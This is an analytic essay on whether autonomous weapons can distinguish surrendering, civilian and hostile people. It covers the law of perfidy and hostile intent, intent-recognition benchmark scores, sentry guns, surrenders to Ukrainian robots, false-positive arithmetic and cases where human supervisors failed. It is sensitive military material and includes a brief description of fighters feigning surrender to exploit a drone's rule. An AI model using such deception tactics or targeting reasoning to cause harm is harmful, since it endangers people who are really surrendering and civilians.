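Article 37 of Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading enemies to believe that the law entitles them to protection, or obliges them to give it, "with intent to betray that confidence". Examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. Tricks such as camouflage and decoys are lawful, so Ukraine was allowed to use wooden rocket launchers as decoys.

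If the man waves his white shirt until he is close and then shoots a guard, he has committed perfidy. His intent is part of the definition of perfidy, but the court that tries him has to establish it. The guards only have to decide whether to accept his surrender, and they should accept it unless he commits a hostile act or they have good evidence that the offer is false, such as an earlier fake surrender by the same man.

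False surrenders also endanger people who surrender honestly later, because soldiers become less willing to believe them. If enemy fighters learn that an autonomous drone never attacks anyone with raised hands, they can cross open ground with their hands up and pick up their rifles on the other side. If the drone's owner then removes the rule, the drone will attack people who are really surrendering. It is unclear whether fooling software counts as betraying an adversary's confidence when no person is watching.

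### Hostile intent at the checkpoint

The guards at the checkpoint may not know who the man is. They will probably rely on their rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005) set the basic rules for American operations worldwide and define hostile intent as the threat of imminent force, where "imminent" need not mean immediate. Other parts of the document are secret, but this definition is public. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016) traces it to excerpts that the Army reprints in a handbook.

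Hostile intent matters most when a person's status is unknown. Once a competent authority has declared an enemy force hostile, American troops can attack its members without waiting for signs of a threat. The experts the ICRC consulted agreed that hostile intent is not a term of the law of war. They generally thought it unhelpful, confusing or even dangerous to use it to decide which civilians are taking a direct part in hostilities. For example, a soldier may have a right to defend himself against a violent thief, but that doesn't make the thief a participant in the war.

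Guards can watch a person's speed, distance and reaction to shouted warnings, but all of these can mislead. Gaston (2017) writes that international forces in Afghanistan killed civilians who came too close to checkpoints or convoys, who ran away when troops approached, or who were tending crops and irrigation ditches. Soldiers treated both approaching and fleeing as signs of an imminent threat, so almost any movement could look suspicious to a soldier who was already afraid.

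The guards' fear is reasonable, because a wrong guess could kill them. A machine guarding an empty road can wait until the man fires, since only equipment is at risk. It loses this advantage when it is protecting people, who may die while it waits.

### What a sensor could record

The table lists the facts that would change the answer for the running man and shows which of them a good camera and microphone could record at close range.

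| Test | Facts that would change the answer | Could a sensor record them? |
|---|---|---|
| Combatant status | He wears an enemy uniform, or fights full-time for an armed group | The uniform, yes; his role in a group, rarely |
| Threshold of harm | The long object is a rifle, not a pipe | Usually, with a clear view |
| Direct causation | He is on his way to a specific attack | His route, yes; his destination or plan, no |
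| Belligerent nexus | He is attacking for one side, or escaping from robbers | The robbers, if they are in view; the purpose, only with wider knowledge |
| Surrender | He raises his hands, drops his weapon, or shows a white flag | Yes |
| Perfidy | He means to shoot once the guards relax | No, until he reaches for a weapon |
| Hostile intent | He keeps coming after a warning he understood | His movement, yes; whether he understood, rarely |

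Even when a sensor records a fact, software still has to interpret it correctly, which is a separate problem. The facts in the rows marked "no" or "rarely" are harder to establish, because a better camera wouldn't help. A human approver watching the same video would lack these facts too, but might know that robbers have been active on the road, or could telephone the next checkpoint and ask.

### Three meanings of "reading intent"

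People who argue about whether machines can read intent often mean different things by "reading intent". Some mean inferring a mental state, which is working out what someone wants or believes, such as whether a man hates the guards. Others mean predicting an act, which is estimating what he will do next. Others mean recognising a conventional signal, which is a gesture with an agreed meaning, such as raised hands.

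The law almost never requires attackers to infer a target's mental state. It requires them to recognise a signal of surrender. Self-defence under rules of engagement depends on predicting what a person will do. A guard who expects a man approaching him to shoot doesn't need to know whether the man acts from conviction or because someone is holding his family hostage. Mental states are still useful evidence for a prediction, and people constantly use them that way. A guard who realises that the man is terrified of something behind him will expect him to run past rather than attack.

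*Bombs, Bots* argues that direct participation can also be judged largely by recognising objects. In a war where fighters and civilians dress alike, an autonomous weapon could treat each person as a civilian until it detects them pointing a weapon at friendly troops or protected people. It concedes that lookouts, people who call in mortar fire by telephone, and people who lay bombs can be hard to detect, and suggests that a cautious weapon would not attack them.

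This rule would prevent many of the mistakes made at the Afghan checkpoints, but it would also spare some real attackers. The weapon would still kill some protected civilians, such as a villager who aims a rifle at marauding soldiers. Such cases are probably rare in a firefight, but more common where many households own guns. The larger difficulty is that a commander might not keep to such a restrictive rule after a lookout whom the weapon had spared guided mortar fire onto his troops.

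### Mistakes that a commander expects

*Bombs, Bots* argues that a weapon can be lawful even when its user knows it will mistake some civilians for fighters. In its example, an enemy command centre in a city contains mostly soldiers, along with five to ten civilian workers. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and this target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone inside, or send in an armed drone. The drone recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a broom for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. It will probably kill three to five civilians.

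The article argues that the drone doesn't violate distinction, because distinction applies to people's attacks and not to a machine's classifications. The commander has aimed the drone at the command centre, as he would have aimed the bomb, which can't distinguish cleaners from colonels at all. Since attackers must take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm, the commander may even be obliged to choose the drone.

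If these are the only two options, choosing the drone seems right. But the duty to minimise harm also applies to a third option, a drone that sends its pictures to a person who approves each shot. An approver who could recognise a broom would save some of the cleaners. If the link works and the delay doesn't ruin the attack, the argument for using the drone instead of the bomb also supports adding the approver. The example also depends on the command centre already being a lawful target. When a drone searches a street for armed men, no such building can justify mistakenly attacking a man with a broom, because each person the drone attacks has to be a lawful target.

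### Tanks, radars and missiles

Weapons that attack equipment avoid most of these problems. A tank is a military objective by its nature, even when parked. Recognising one only requires identifying an object, although a weapon may still confuse a tank with a bulldozer. An incoming missile is easier still, since it has no crew, no civilian use and no way to surrender.

Objects that also have civilian uses are harder to identify as military objectives. Under Article 52 of Protocol I, an object can become a military objective through its nature, location, use or purpose, if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. "Purpose" means intended future use, so the status of an empty school can depend on whether the enemy plans to turn it into a barracks. The US manual notes that oil distribution facilities have counted as military objectives. Whether a petrol station like the one at Zaporizhzhia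 qualifies depends largely on who fills up there, and software trained to recognise propane tanks can't determine that.

Vehicles also have people in them. A civilian who drives an ammunition truck far from the front is still a civilian, although the truck is a lawful target, and an attacker has to weigh his likely death when judging whether the attack is proportionate. Crews can surrender: a ship's crew may lower its flag, a pilot may waggle the aircraft's wings, and a tank crew can climb out with their hands up. A radar-homing weapon such as the Harpy cannot detect any of this, because it senses only radar emissions. It may lose its target if the operators switch the radar off and walk out to surrender, but it will still dive on the radar if they leave it running.

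Article 42 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone parachuting from an aircraft in distress, but paratroopers are lawful targets during their descent. A camera would record a person under a parachute in both cases, but an attacker who had seen the aircraft burning would know which rule applied.

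## Can a machine tell hostile people from harmless or surrendering ones?

Software can find the people in a video, label what they are carrying and predict where they will be a few seconds later. It is much less reliable at working out what they mean to do. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often any weapon's software recognises a surrender. In the best-documented surrenders to robots in Ukraine, a human was controlling the robot.

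### What software gets from a video

When the man in the earlier example runs towards a checkpoint at dusk with a long object, a detector draws one box around him and another around the object, which it labels "rifle" or "pipe" with a confidence score. Such labels can be badly wrong even in good conditions. In October 2025, a system that searches school camera footage for guns flagged a pupil's crisp packet as a possible gun in Baltimore County, Maryland, and armed police handcuffed him. Security staff had already cancelled the alert, but the school's principal had not noticed the cancellation.

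Detecting posture requires a different kind of program, called a pose estimator. It marks points on the body, often 17 of them, including the shoulders, elbows, wrists and knees, and joins them into a stick figure. A programmer can then write a rule for raised hands, for example that both wrists must stay above the shoulders for one second. This rule matches a surrendering man, but also a man holding a crate on his head or a soldier aiming a shotgun at the drone above him. It misses a wounded man who can't lift his arms. Wrist height is also hard to measure with a camera pointed straight down.

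The simplest way to predict a person's path is to multiply their velocity by time and add the result to their position. A man 50 metres from a checkpoint who runs towards it at 5 metres per second will reach it in 10 seconds. Trained models also allow for turns and for other people in the way. A common test gives them 3.2 seconds of someone's movement and has them predict the next 4.8 seconds, in which the running man would cover 24 metres. The guards can use a good prediction to estimate when he will arrive, but whether he shows hostile intent depends on what he will do when he gets there.

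Designers can combine these measurements. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, an article on robots and surrender, suggests that a robot might identify enemy troops by looking for a human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar echo typical of a firearm. That could work well on an open battlefield, but it would also pick out a farmer with a hunting rifle, or a soldier who had just dropped his rifle at his feet to surrender. Sparrow argues that finding a soldier is much easier than telling whether he has dropped his weapon, left cover and put his hands up.

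### Scores on action and intention

Researchers mostly test these abilities on everyday scenes. V-JEPA 2, a video model that Meta released in June 2025, correctly classified 77.3 per cent of clips in the Something-Something v2 collection. The clips show people performing 174 kinds of action with ordinary objects, including pretending to pick them up. Predicting an action was harder than recognising one. When the model had to predict what a cook would do one second later, its five best guesses included the right action 39.7 per cent of the time. This was a good result for a test with thousands of possible actions, but a guard who relied on such predictions would often be wrong.

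Predicting whether a pedestrian will step into the road is closer to the guards' problem, because there are only two answers. In 2025 researchers at Texas A&M University and KAIST, a South Korean university, reported that their system OmniPredict was right 67 per cent of the time. It used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, without training it for this task. Models trained specifically on pedestrians often score higher, and an army could presumably train one on people approaching checkpoints if it had enough recordings.

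The best-known test of intention in video is IntentQA. *IntentVLM* (2026), which presents a system built for such tests, explains that the model receives a video, a question about someone's intention and five candidate answers. Some questions are about why a person did something, and others are about what the person will do next. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time, and people choose the official answer 78.49 per cent of the time. When Jiapeng Li and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, their system scored about 58 per cent. By 2024, systems that turned the video into captions and passed them to GPT-4 had reached about 67 per cent.

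These scores overstate how much the models get from the video. In the 2023 experiments, a language model that received the questions and answers but no video scored about 52 per cent, because people usually do the most plausible thing. *IntentQA* (2026), a later paper on the same test, therefore adds five "contrast sets" meant to expose models that rely on this pattern. In a typical contrast set, a small change to the question or the scene makes a different answer right. A soldier who surrenders in the middle of a firefight is doing something unusual, so a model that relies on what people usually do there will tend to classify him as a fighter.

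People disagree with the official answer more than a fifth of the time, even for calm videos of daily life, which suggests that some of the questions have no clear answer. A model that scored 85 per cent would match the official answers more often than people do, but this wouldn't prove that it was better at judging strangers.

Models have also done poorly at reading how people behave towards each other. In 2025 Kathy Garcia, Leyla Isik and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested how well more than 350 models could predict people's ratings of three-second video clips, such as whether the people in a clip were communicating. No model predicted all the ratings well. MuMA-ToM, a test presented the same year, includes questions on whether one person in a simulated household is trying to help or hinder another. People got about 94 per cent right, the best general-purpose model about 56 per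 cent, and a system designed for the task about 77 per cent.

Companies have since replaced most of the models behind these scores, and newer ones would probably do better. But none of these tests includes combatants or surrendering soldiers, and no other public test appears to include them. Armies may have their own tests and keep the results secret.

### The South Korean sentry gun

The claim that a machine can already recognise surrender usually goes back to the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed for South Korea's border with the North. Prototypes appeared in 2006, with cameras, heat and motion detectors, and a machine gun. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, notes that the gun could "reportedly" recognise arms held high. Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*,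 gives the example of an intruder who drops a weapon and raises both hands. Neither source cites any test results. A 2007 photograph published by Human Rights Watch (2012) shows the gun during a test with a "surrendering enemy soldier", but one staged surrender isn't enough to calculate an error rate, and the photograph doesn't show whether the software or an operator recognised the gesture.

Sources also disagree about whether the gun could fire by itself. According to SIPRI, it could reportedly only alert an operator, who then took control, spoke to the intruder through the gun's audio system and decided whether to shoot. Samsung said the same. Velez-Green thinks it could probably select and attack targets while a person supervised, and cites a report for the US Office of Naval Research. He also cites the leader of Samsung's team, who said in 2007 that a human "should" make the final decision.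 Velez-Green infers from this that the robot was able to make it, but the word "should" is weak evidence of that.

Sources also disagree about where the SGR-A1 gun was used. Army Technology reported a trial at a guard post on the southern side of the demilitarised zone, the strip of land between the two Koreas. Velez-Green reports that several guns were in operation by 2015. SIPRI says South Korea never put them in the zone, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons there, but tested them in Afghanistan and Iraq. The SGR-A1 was out of service by 2017.

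The gun's designers also avoided most of the problem of telling people apart. According to Velez-Green, they programmed it to treat any human in the demilitarised zone as an enemy, since civilians have almost no way of getting in. An intruder could then protect himself only by raising his hands. The assumption is reasonable, but in October 2012 a North Korean soldier crossed the zone, climbed the fences and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to defect. A gun that recognised only raised hands as a sign of surrender might have shot him as he climbed.

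SIPRI reports that the South Korean company DODAAM designed a later sentry gun, the Super aEgis II, to do everything by itself, including questioning intruders through a speech interface. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and then give the order to fire. The company said in 2015 that every customer used that mode. The gun could reportedly sense explosives under a person's clothing, but SIPRI concludes that these sentry guns could not tell civilians from soldiers, because they mostly recognise patterns of heat and motion.

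### Surrendering to a robot in Ukraine

In the summer of 2025, two Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukrainian ground robots and drones. A pilot several kilometres from the front line was controlling the machines, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cu ce va înlocui Ucraina soldații pe câmpul de luptă*, a Romanian summary of a CNN report. Mykola Zinkevych, who commanded the Ukrainian unit, said nobody fired a shot. He said it was the first time robots and drones had stormed a position and taken prisoners without infantry, but this is hard to confirm.

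Kohlmaier (2026), in *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers*, describes a video from January 2026 in which three Russian soldiers, one of them bleeding, leave a shelter with their hands up, walk towards a robot armed with a machine gun, take off their equipment and lie down. The robot has software that helps to find targets, but it is built for a human operator at a safe distance. enikos.gr's *Ρώσοι στρατιώτες παραδίδονται σε ουκρανικό ρομπότ στο πεδίο της μάχης* also calls it remotely controlled and adds that an aerial drone was watching. The video comes from the robot's maker, DevDroid, and nobody has verified it independently. Kohlmaier places the scene near Pokrovsk, but Dagens' *Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukraine's drone forces without a single shot*, citing DevDroid, describes three soldiers surrendering to a ground robot near Lyman. These may be two incidents, or one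 account may have the place wrong.

In March 2026 a Ukrainian brigade reported capturing four Russian soldiers who had moved about 26 kilometres through a gas pipeline. Drone operators attacked the soldiers, released smoke to drive them out of cover, and accepted their surrender when they came out with raised hands. The operators had to recognise that people they had just been attacking were now protected from attack. An autonomous weapon would have to recognise the same change, possibly within a second or two.

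Some surrenders take days. 24 Kanal's *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю* (2026) describes a two-day operation in which Ukrainian forces used a drone with a loudspeaker to persuade three Russians to lay down their arms and follow it to Ukrainian lines. RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, reports a similar case in *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (2026), in which a Russian drone guided a trapped Ukrainian soldier to Russian positions. RIA Novosti's account is unverified.

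Surrenders to drones and robots appear to be increasing, although these figures too come from Ukraine, one of the warring sides. Ukraine's defence minister said that more than 100 Russians surrendered after encounters with drone units in the winter of 2026. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, report that Ukraine claimed over 250 prisoners from one operation that used robots dropped behind Russian lines and armoured vehicles packed with explosives.

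These cases show that a drone's camera often gives a person a good enough view to recognise surrender, but not that software can do it, because no report credits software with the decision to spare anyone. They are also a biased sample, since armies like to publish videos of prisoners and have little reason to publish a video of a drone killing a man with his hands up. A ground robot or a hovering drone can wait while an operator gives instructions, which a drone already diving at a soldier can't do.

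### When hostile people are rare

A weapon that classifies people with high accuracy can still attack mostly harmless people if few of the people it watches are hostile. Suppose a drone watches 1,000 people in a town, of whom 10 are hostile. It flags 95 per cent of hostile people (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 95 per cent of harmless people (its specificity). On average, it flags 9.5 hostile people and 49.5 harmless ones, which is 5 per cent of the 990 harmless people in the town. Only about 16 per cent of the people it flags are hostile.

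In general, the share of flagged people who are hostile is

*sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]

where *s* is the sensitivity, *c* is the specificity and *p* is the share of people in view who are hostile.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Hostile people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of flagged people who are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 99% | 99% | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
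| 99% | 99.9% | 9.9 | 1.0 | 91% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from specificity, because there are so many more harmless people to make mistakes about.

The result also depends heavily on where the drone is. Over a trench where 900 of 1,000 people are hostile, the drone with 95 per cent sensitivity and specificity would be right about 99 per cent of the people it flagged. A single accuracy figure is therefore close to meaningless. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* criticises opponents of these weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure when it depends on the context and the user. The same criticism applies to supporters who quote a high score from a test range. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armies generally use autonomous weapons against targets such as missiles, radars and warships in places without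 civilians, but have recently begun to loosen these limits. If they move the same software from a trench to a town, it will make many more wrongful engagements.

The calculation assumes that the drone assesses each person once. If it instead assesses each person 100 times in an hour and attacks after any positive result, a specificity of 99.9 per cent gives each harmless person about a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in that hour, assuming errors are independent. The drone then flags about 94 harmless people along with the 10 hostile ones, and the share of flagged people who are hostile falls from 91 per cent to about 10 per cent.

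Requiring several positive results has the opposite effect. If the drone with 95 per cent sensitivity and specificity flags only people who test positive twice, and the errors are independent, about 78 per cent of those it flags are hostile. In practice the errors won't be independent, because a pipe that looks like a rifle in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

A soldier with 95 per cent sensitivity and specificity would shoot just as many harmless people as the drone, so the calculation isn't an argument against machines in particular. Human approval could help if the approver's mistakes were independent of the software's, because it would then have the same effect as a second positive result. But an approver who sees only the same blurred picture may make the same mistakes.

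It also assumes that everyone is either hostile or harmless and that someone knows which each person is. A villager who carries a rifle to guard his goats is a borderline case until he does something with it. The sensitivity and specificity also have to hold on the battlefield, where an enemy can dress its fighters to look like everyone else.

Rarity matters less when the weapon has to recognise surrender. The people at risk are those whose surrender it misses, and their number depends only on how many people surrender and how often the software fails to recognise it. If 250 soldiers surrendered to weapons that recognised 95 per cent of surrenders, the weapons would attack 12 or 13 of them. Mistaking fighters for people surrendering would only let some fighters escape, at least until the enemy learnt to cause such mistakes on purpose.

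### Sharkey and Asaro on what machines lack

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, argued in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that robots cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. He wrote that robots' vision was too poor and that nobody had defined "civilian" precisely enough to program. He added that robots lacked the common sense to interpret situations such as insurgents burying their dead or fighters forcing children to carry empty rifles.

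The argument that machines couldn't see well enough was strong in 2012, but cheap drones can now recognise people and vehicles. The argument that a computer needs a precise definition of a civilian has also weakened, because engineers can train a model on labelled examples instead, and a vision-language model can apply the word without a definition from its user. But someone still has to label the examples correctly. To label a video of armed villagers, a person needs to know whether the villagers belonged to an armed group, and the video may not show it.

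Sharkey's argument about common sense has held up better. A current vision-language model can usually recognise a funeral in a clear photograph, but recognising one reliably in shaky drone video is much harder. His examples also concern decency, not only law. Insurgents at a graveside may still be lawful targets, and a commander might spare them anyway. A programmer can write a rule against attacking funerals, but can't list every situation in which a decent person would hold back.

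Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, has a different objection. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), he argued that people have a duty not to let a machine decide whether to kill. In his view, the law of war requires human judgement about the particular case, as a trial does, and people would violate this duty even if the weapon never made a mistake.

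One reply to Asaro is that a person does decide, because a commander chooses the area, the permitted targets and the rule for firing. Asaro could answer that the commander has never considered the particular person the weapon kills. The disagreement is over whether everyone killed in war is owed an individual judgement. The law doesn't seem to require one for soldiers in uniform, since an army may shell a barracks without considering each person inside. Asaro's argument is more persuasive for someone whose status is in doubt, like the man at the checkpoint, because the law does require a judgement about him.

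### Sparrow on surrender

Critics often claim that machines will miss the subtle signs of surrender. Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, gives the most detailed version of this argument. He observes that signs of surrender vary between countries and between types of unit, and concludes that recognising surrender means recognising an intention. A soldier who surrenders intends to stop fighting and to put himself under enemy control. He also intends his enemies to notice this, and to make it clear enough that they could not reasonably miss it.

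*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that soldiers have no duty to read minds. That reply works for raised hands and white flags, which software could learn to recognise by shape and movement. Sparrow's account fits improvised signals better. A soldier who walks slowly behind a loudspeaker drone with his hands at his sides is surrendering, but only someone who has followed the events of the previous ten minutes could tell.

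Feigned surrender makes the problem harder. If soldiers raise their hands and then open fire as soon as the weapon breaks off its attack, the weapon could plausibly detect the trick. Sparrow points out that it would then have to decide what to do when the same unit raises its hands again. To attack, it would need to be very confident that the first surrender was false and that the soldiers are trying the same trick again.

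An honest surrender can also end in renewed fighting, because a flying weapon can't take prisoners. Sparrow argues that soldiers who surrender to one may take up arms again if nobody collects them within a reasonable time. Their enemy may then suspect every surrender to a machine, which he thinks would be disastrous. The Ukrainian operators avoided this problem by leading prisoners to Ukrainian lines.

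Sparrow describes three standards a robot might have to meet: matching soldiers' actual performance in the field, matching soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or coming close to perfection. Suppose tired, frightened soldiers recognise 80 of every 100 surrenders and careful ones would recognise 95. A robot that recognises 90 would save lives if it replaced the tired soldiers, but it would give surrendering enemies less care than the law expects of a person. Sparrow doesn't choose between the standards. He thinks people who judge rules of war by their results should accept the lowest, while people who think surrendering soldiers have a right not to be attacked should demand more.

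Sparrow also considers ways around the problem. The engineer John Canning proposed that autonomous weapons attack only unmanned systems, enemy weapons, or forces that are firing at that moment. A soldier who is shooting clearly hasn't surrendered, so the last option would work, but enemy troops would learn to stop firing whenever such a weapon was near. Sparrow concedes that this would be useful, though he thinks the restriction gives up much of the weapon's military value. Another idea is for every unit to carry an electronic beacon that signals surrender. A machine could easily detect the signal, but the enemy could easily abuse it.

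A robot could also ask a person for permission, but Sparrow points out that it would have to do so before every attack. If it asks only when it classifies a case as doubtful, it won't ask about a surrender that it has confidently misclassified as fighting. This is a good argument against sending only the hard cases to a human. Sparrow adds that asking every time would mean giving up the speed and independence from radio links that make autonomous weapons attractive.

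Sparrow concludes that a weapon unable to recognise surrender may still be acceptable if it strikes soon after launch, but he is much more doubtful about one that searches for hours.

### Soldiers who cannot fight back

Umbrello and Wood (2021) argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that some soldiers should be protected even if they never signal surrender. The law treats people in an enemy's power as hors de combat, or out of the fight, and protects them from attack. If autonomous weapons become much more capable than human soldiers, they reason, the soldiers facing them will increasingly be in the weapons' power. Each type of weapon would need its own standard for when a soldier is helpless, because that depends on what both sides can do.

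This means that the better the weapon, the fewer soldiers it is permitted to attack. The weapon would also have to estimate whether a soldier could still harm anyone, instead of looking for a gesture of surrender. For example, it would have to distinguish a man with a shotgun, who can shoot down a small drone, from a man with an empty pistol, who probably can't.

One of Umbrello and Wood's peer reviewers, who had spent more than 20 years in the military, doubted that current autonomous weapons were more effective than humans and thought machines were especially weak in situations that call for social and emotional skills. If so, few soldiers are yet in the power of a machine in the sense the argument needs. Armies would also resist treating defenceless soldiers as hors de combat. They have long bombed troops who had no air defences, and a soldier who is helpless today may be dangerous again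 tomorrow. The argument seems strongest for a single exhausted soldier whom a drone has followed into a dead end, and weakest for a whole army with inferior equipment.

### Machines without fear or anger

The main opposing argument is the American roboticist Ronald Arkin's claim that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge. They also don't have to protect themselves, so they can hold fire until they have better information. Velez-Green makes a similar case for the SGR-A1 and adds that a robot doesn't get tired or distracted. According to Sparrow, Arkin compares robots with how soldiers actually behave, so a robot would save lives even if it were only less bad than they are.

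Fear and anger lead soldiers to attack people they should not, as at the Afghan checkpoints. Removing emotion would prevent those mistakes, but a weapon could still mistake a broom for a rifle, and it would lack the pity that sometimes leads soldiers to spare people. Arkin's point about self-preservation is stronger. A machine that does not need to protect itself could wait for someone to fire, so it could kill fewer innocent people than a soldier would, even if it recognized threats less accurately.

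A robot waits only if its owner's firing rule requires it, though, and waiting becomes expensive if it loses a robot each time. A small attack drone explodes when it attacks, so it can't fire a warning shot or stop after wounding someone. Arkin's claim is also a forecast about what robots could do, and without a public test on surrender or hostile intent, nobody outside the armies can check how close current weapons are to fulfilling it.

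### Which limits will last?

Sparrow wrote in 2015 that he saw no reason in principle why a robot could not recognise surrender, since people can. He expected the task to remain difficult for perhaps several decades, partly because even the best computer vision at the time could not reliably recognise objects from a moving machine in natural light. Computer vision has improved much faster than he expected, so it would be unwise to assume that recognising raised hands will stay difficult for long.

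Training data may now be the bigger obstacle. Real surrenders are rare, and the published videos mostly show surrenders that were accepted. A training set built from them would contain few soldiers who were hit by a drone with their hands only half raised, and a model would need those examples most. Armies that keep their drone footage could collect such examples, and actors could stage others, although staged surrenders will lack some of the smoke, panic and injuries of real ones.

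Progress in common sense is harder to forecast. Models have improved at questions about everyday intentions, but partly by relying on what people usually do, and nobody has shown that this improvement carries over to a battlefield. The lack of common sense is probably a limit of present technology. Even if machines overcome it, video will still not show whether the running man knows about the bomb in his pipe. Asaro's objection will also stand, because it does not depend on how well machines perform.

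## Do human operators catch the errors and attacks?

People who must approve each attack catch some of a machine's mistakes, but they miss many and occasionally add their own. They do best when they have time and information from a source other than the machine. American crews shot down an airliner in 1988 and two friendly aircraft in 2003, even though people were supervising the weapons. In 1983, a Soviet officer correctly dismissed a computer's warning of a nuclear attack. No enemy had hacked or deceived the equipment in these cases, but the people involved had to decide whether to believe the information they had, as someone approving attacks by a deceived weapon would.

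### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. Minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 290 people on board. Recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar, computers and displays, let investigators compare what the system had measured with what the crew had reported.

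According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the airliner was climbing steadily inside a civil air route and transmitting a civil identification code. The warship's crew told their captain, Will Rogers, that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. They identified it as an F-14 because of one momentary reading of a military code. The sailor who took the reading had aimed his equipment at the airport and had not moved it to follow the airliner, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

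The false descent is harder to explain. Another sailor reported it repeatedly, eventually shouting, although his own display would have shown the aircraft climbing. A Navy medical team suggested that he was so sure of an attack, his mind rejected data that didn't fit. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* quotes the head of the inquiry, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, as concluding that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

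Captain Rogers's adviser on air defence passed the report on without checking the console in front of him, which showed the true altitude. Rogers was busy with the gunboats and relied on his adviser, and the large screens he was watching could not display altitude. Three other members of the crew also believed that the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. If they had only heard it over the same voice circuit, their agreement was not further evidence of a descent.

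Much of what the crew knew from other sources wrongly suggested that the aircraft was hostile. Iranian F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. The airliner had left 27 minutes late and answered none of the ship's warnings. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight. The ship had detected the aircraft seven minutes and five seconds before Rogers decided to fire. He knew about it for roughly the last four minutes, and had less than one minute for the final decision.

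In this case, Aegis had the right altitude, but crew members misreported it. The inquiry does not support the account in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which says that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the answer. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

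The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an attacker could have struck from the airliner's true height and the crew would have treated an unidentified aircraft much as they treated an F-14. Crowe was defending his own side, and he put most of the blame on Iran. But if he was right, full automation might not have saved the airliner, because a system programmed to attack any unidentified aircraft that flies at a warship during a battle and ignores warnings would also have fired on Flight 655.

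### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery's computers track objects in the air and classify them by how they fly. They can recommend an attack to the crew or, in automatic mode, launch missiles themselves.

On 23 March, as the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait, a Patriot computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification transponder was probably not working. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had little information about the surrounding airspace beyond what their own system displayed. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them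 little practice in recognising false alarms.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide. A 2026 policy paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which cites the Army psychologist John Hawley, puts the time between detection and impact at less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different intervals. If the British figure is right, the crew could have waited, because the inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

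The Army responded by keeping Patriot launchers on standby, so that they couldn't fire until somebody took a deliberate step. On 2 April, when a battery's computer displayed what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, an officer took that step by ordering the launchers to "ready". He meant only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired at once, destroying the F/A-18. Hawley concluded that the officer either didn't know this would happen or forgot it in the heat of the moment.

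Americans for Responsible Innovation concludes from this history that people who supervise fast weapons tend to approve the machine's decisions. Both shootdowns fit that pattern, but Patriots also destroyed real Iraqi missiles in the same campaign, so a crew that waited risked other people's lives.

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then four more, and it rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

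Petrov explained his reasoning in interviews many years later, including one with the *Washington Post* in 1999. He expected a surprise attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new and, he thought, rushed into service. Ground radars, which worked separately from the satellites, showed nothing, although real missiles would not yet have come within their range. He made his decision about five minutes after the first alarm, and said afterwards that he had been only about 50 per cent sure.

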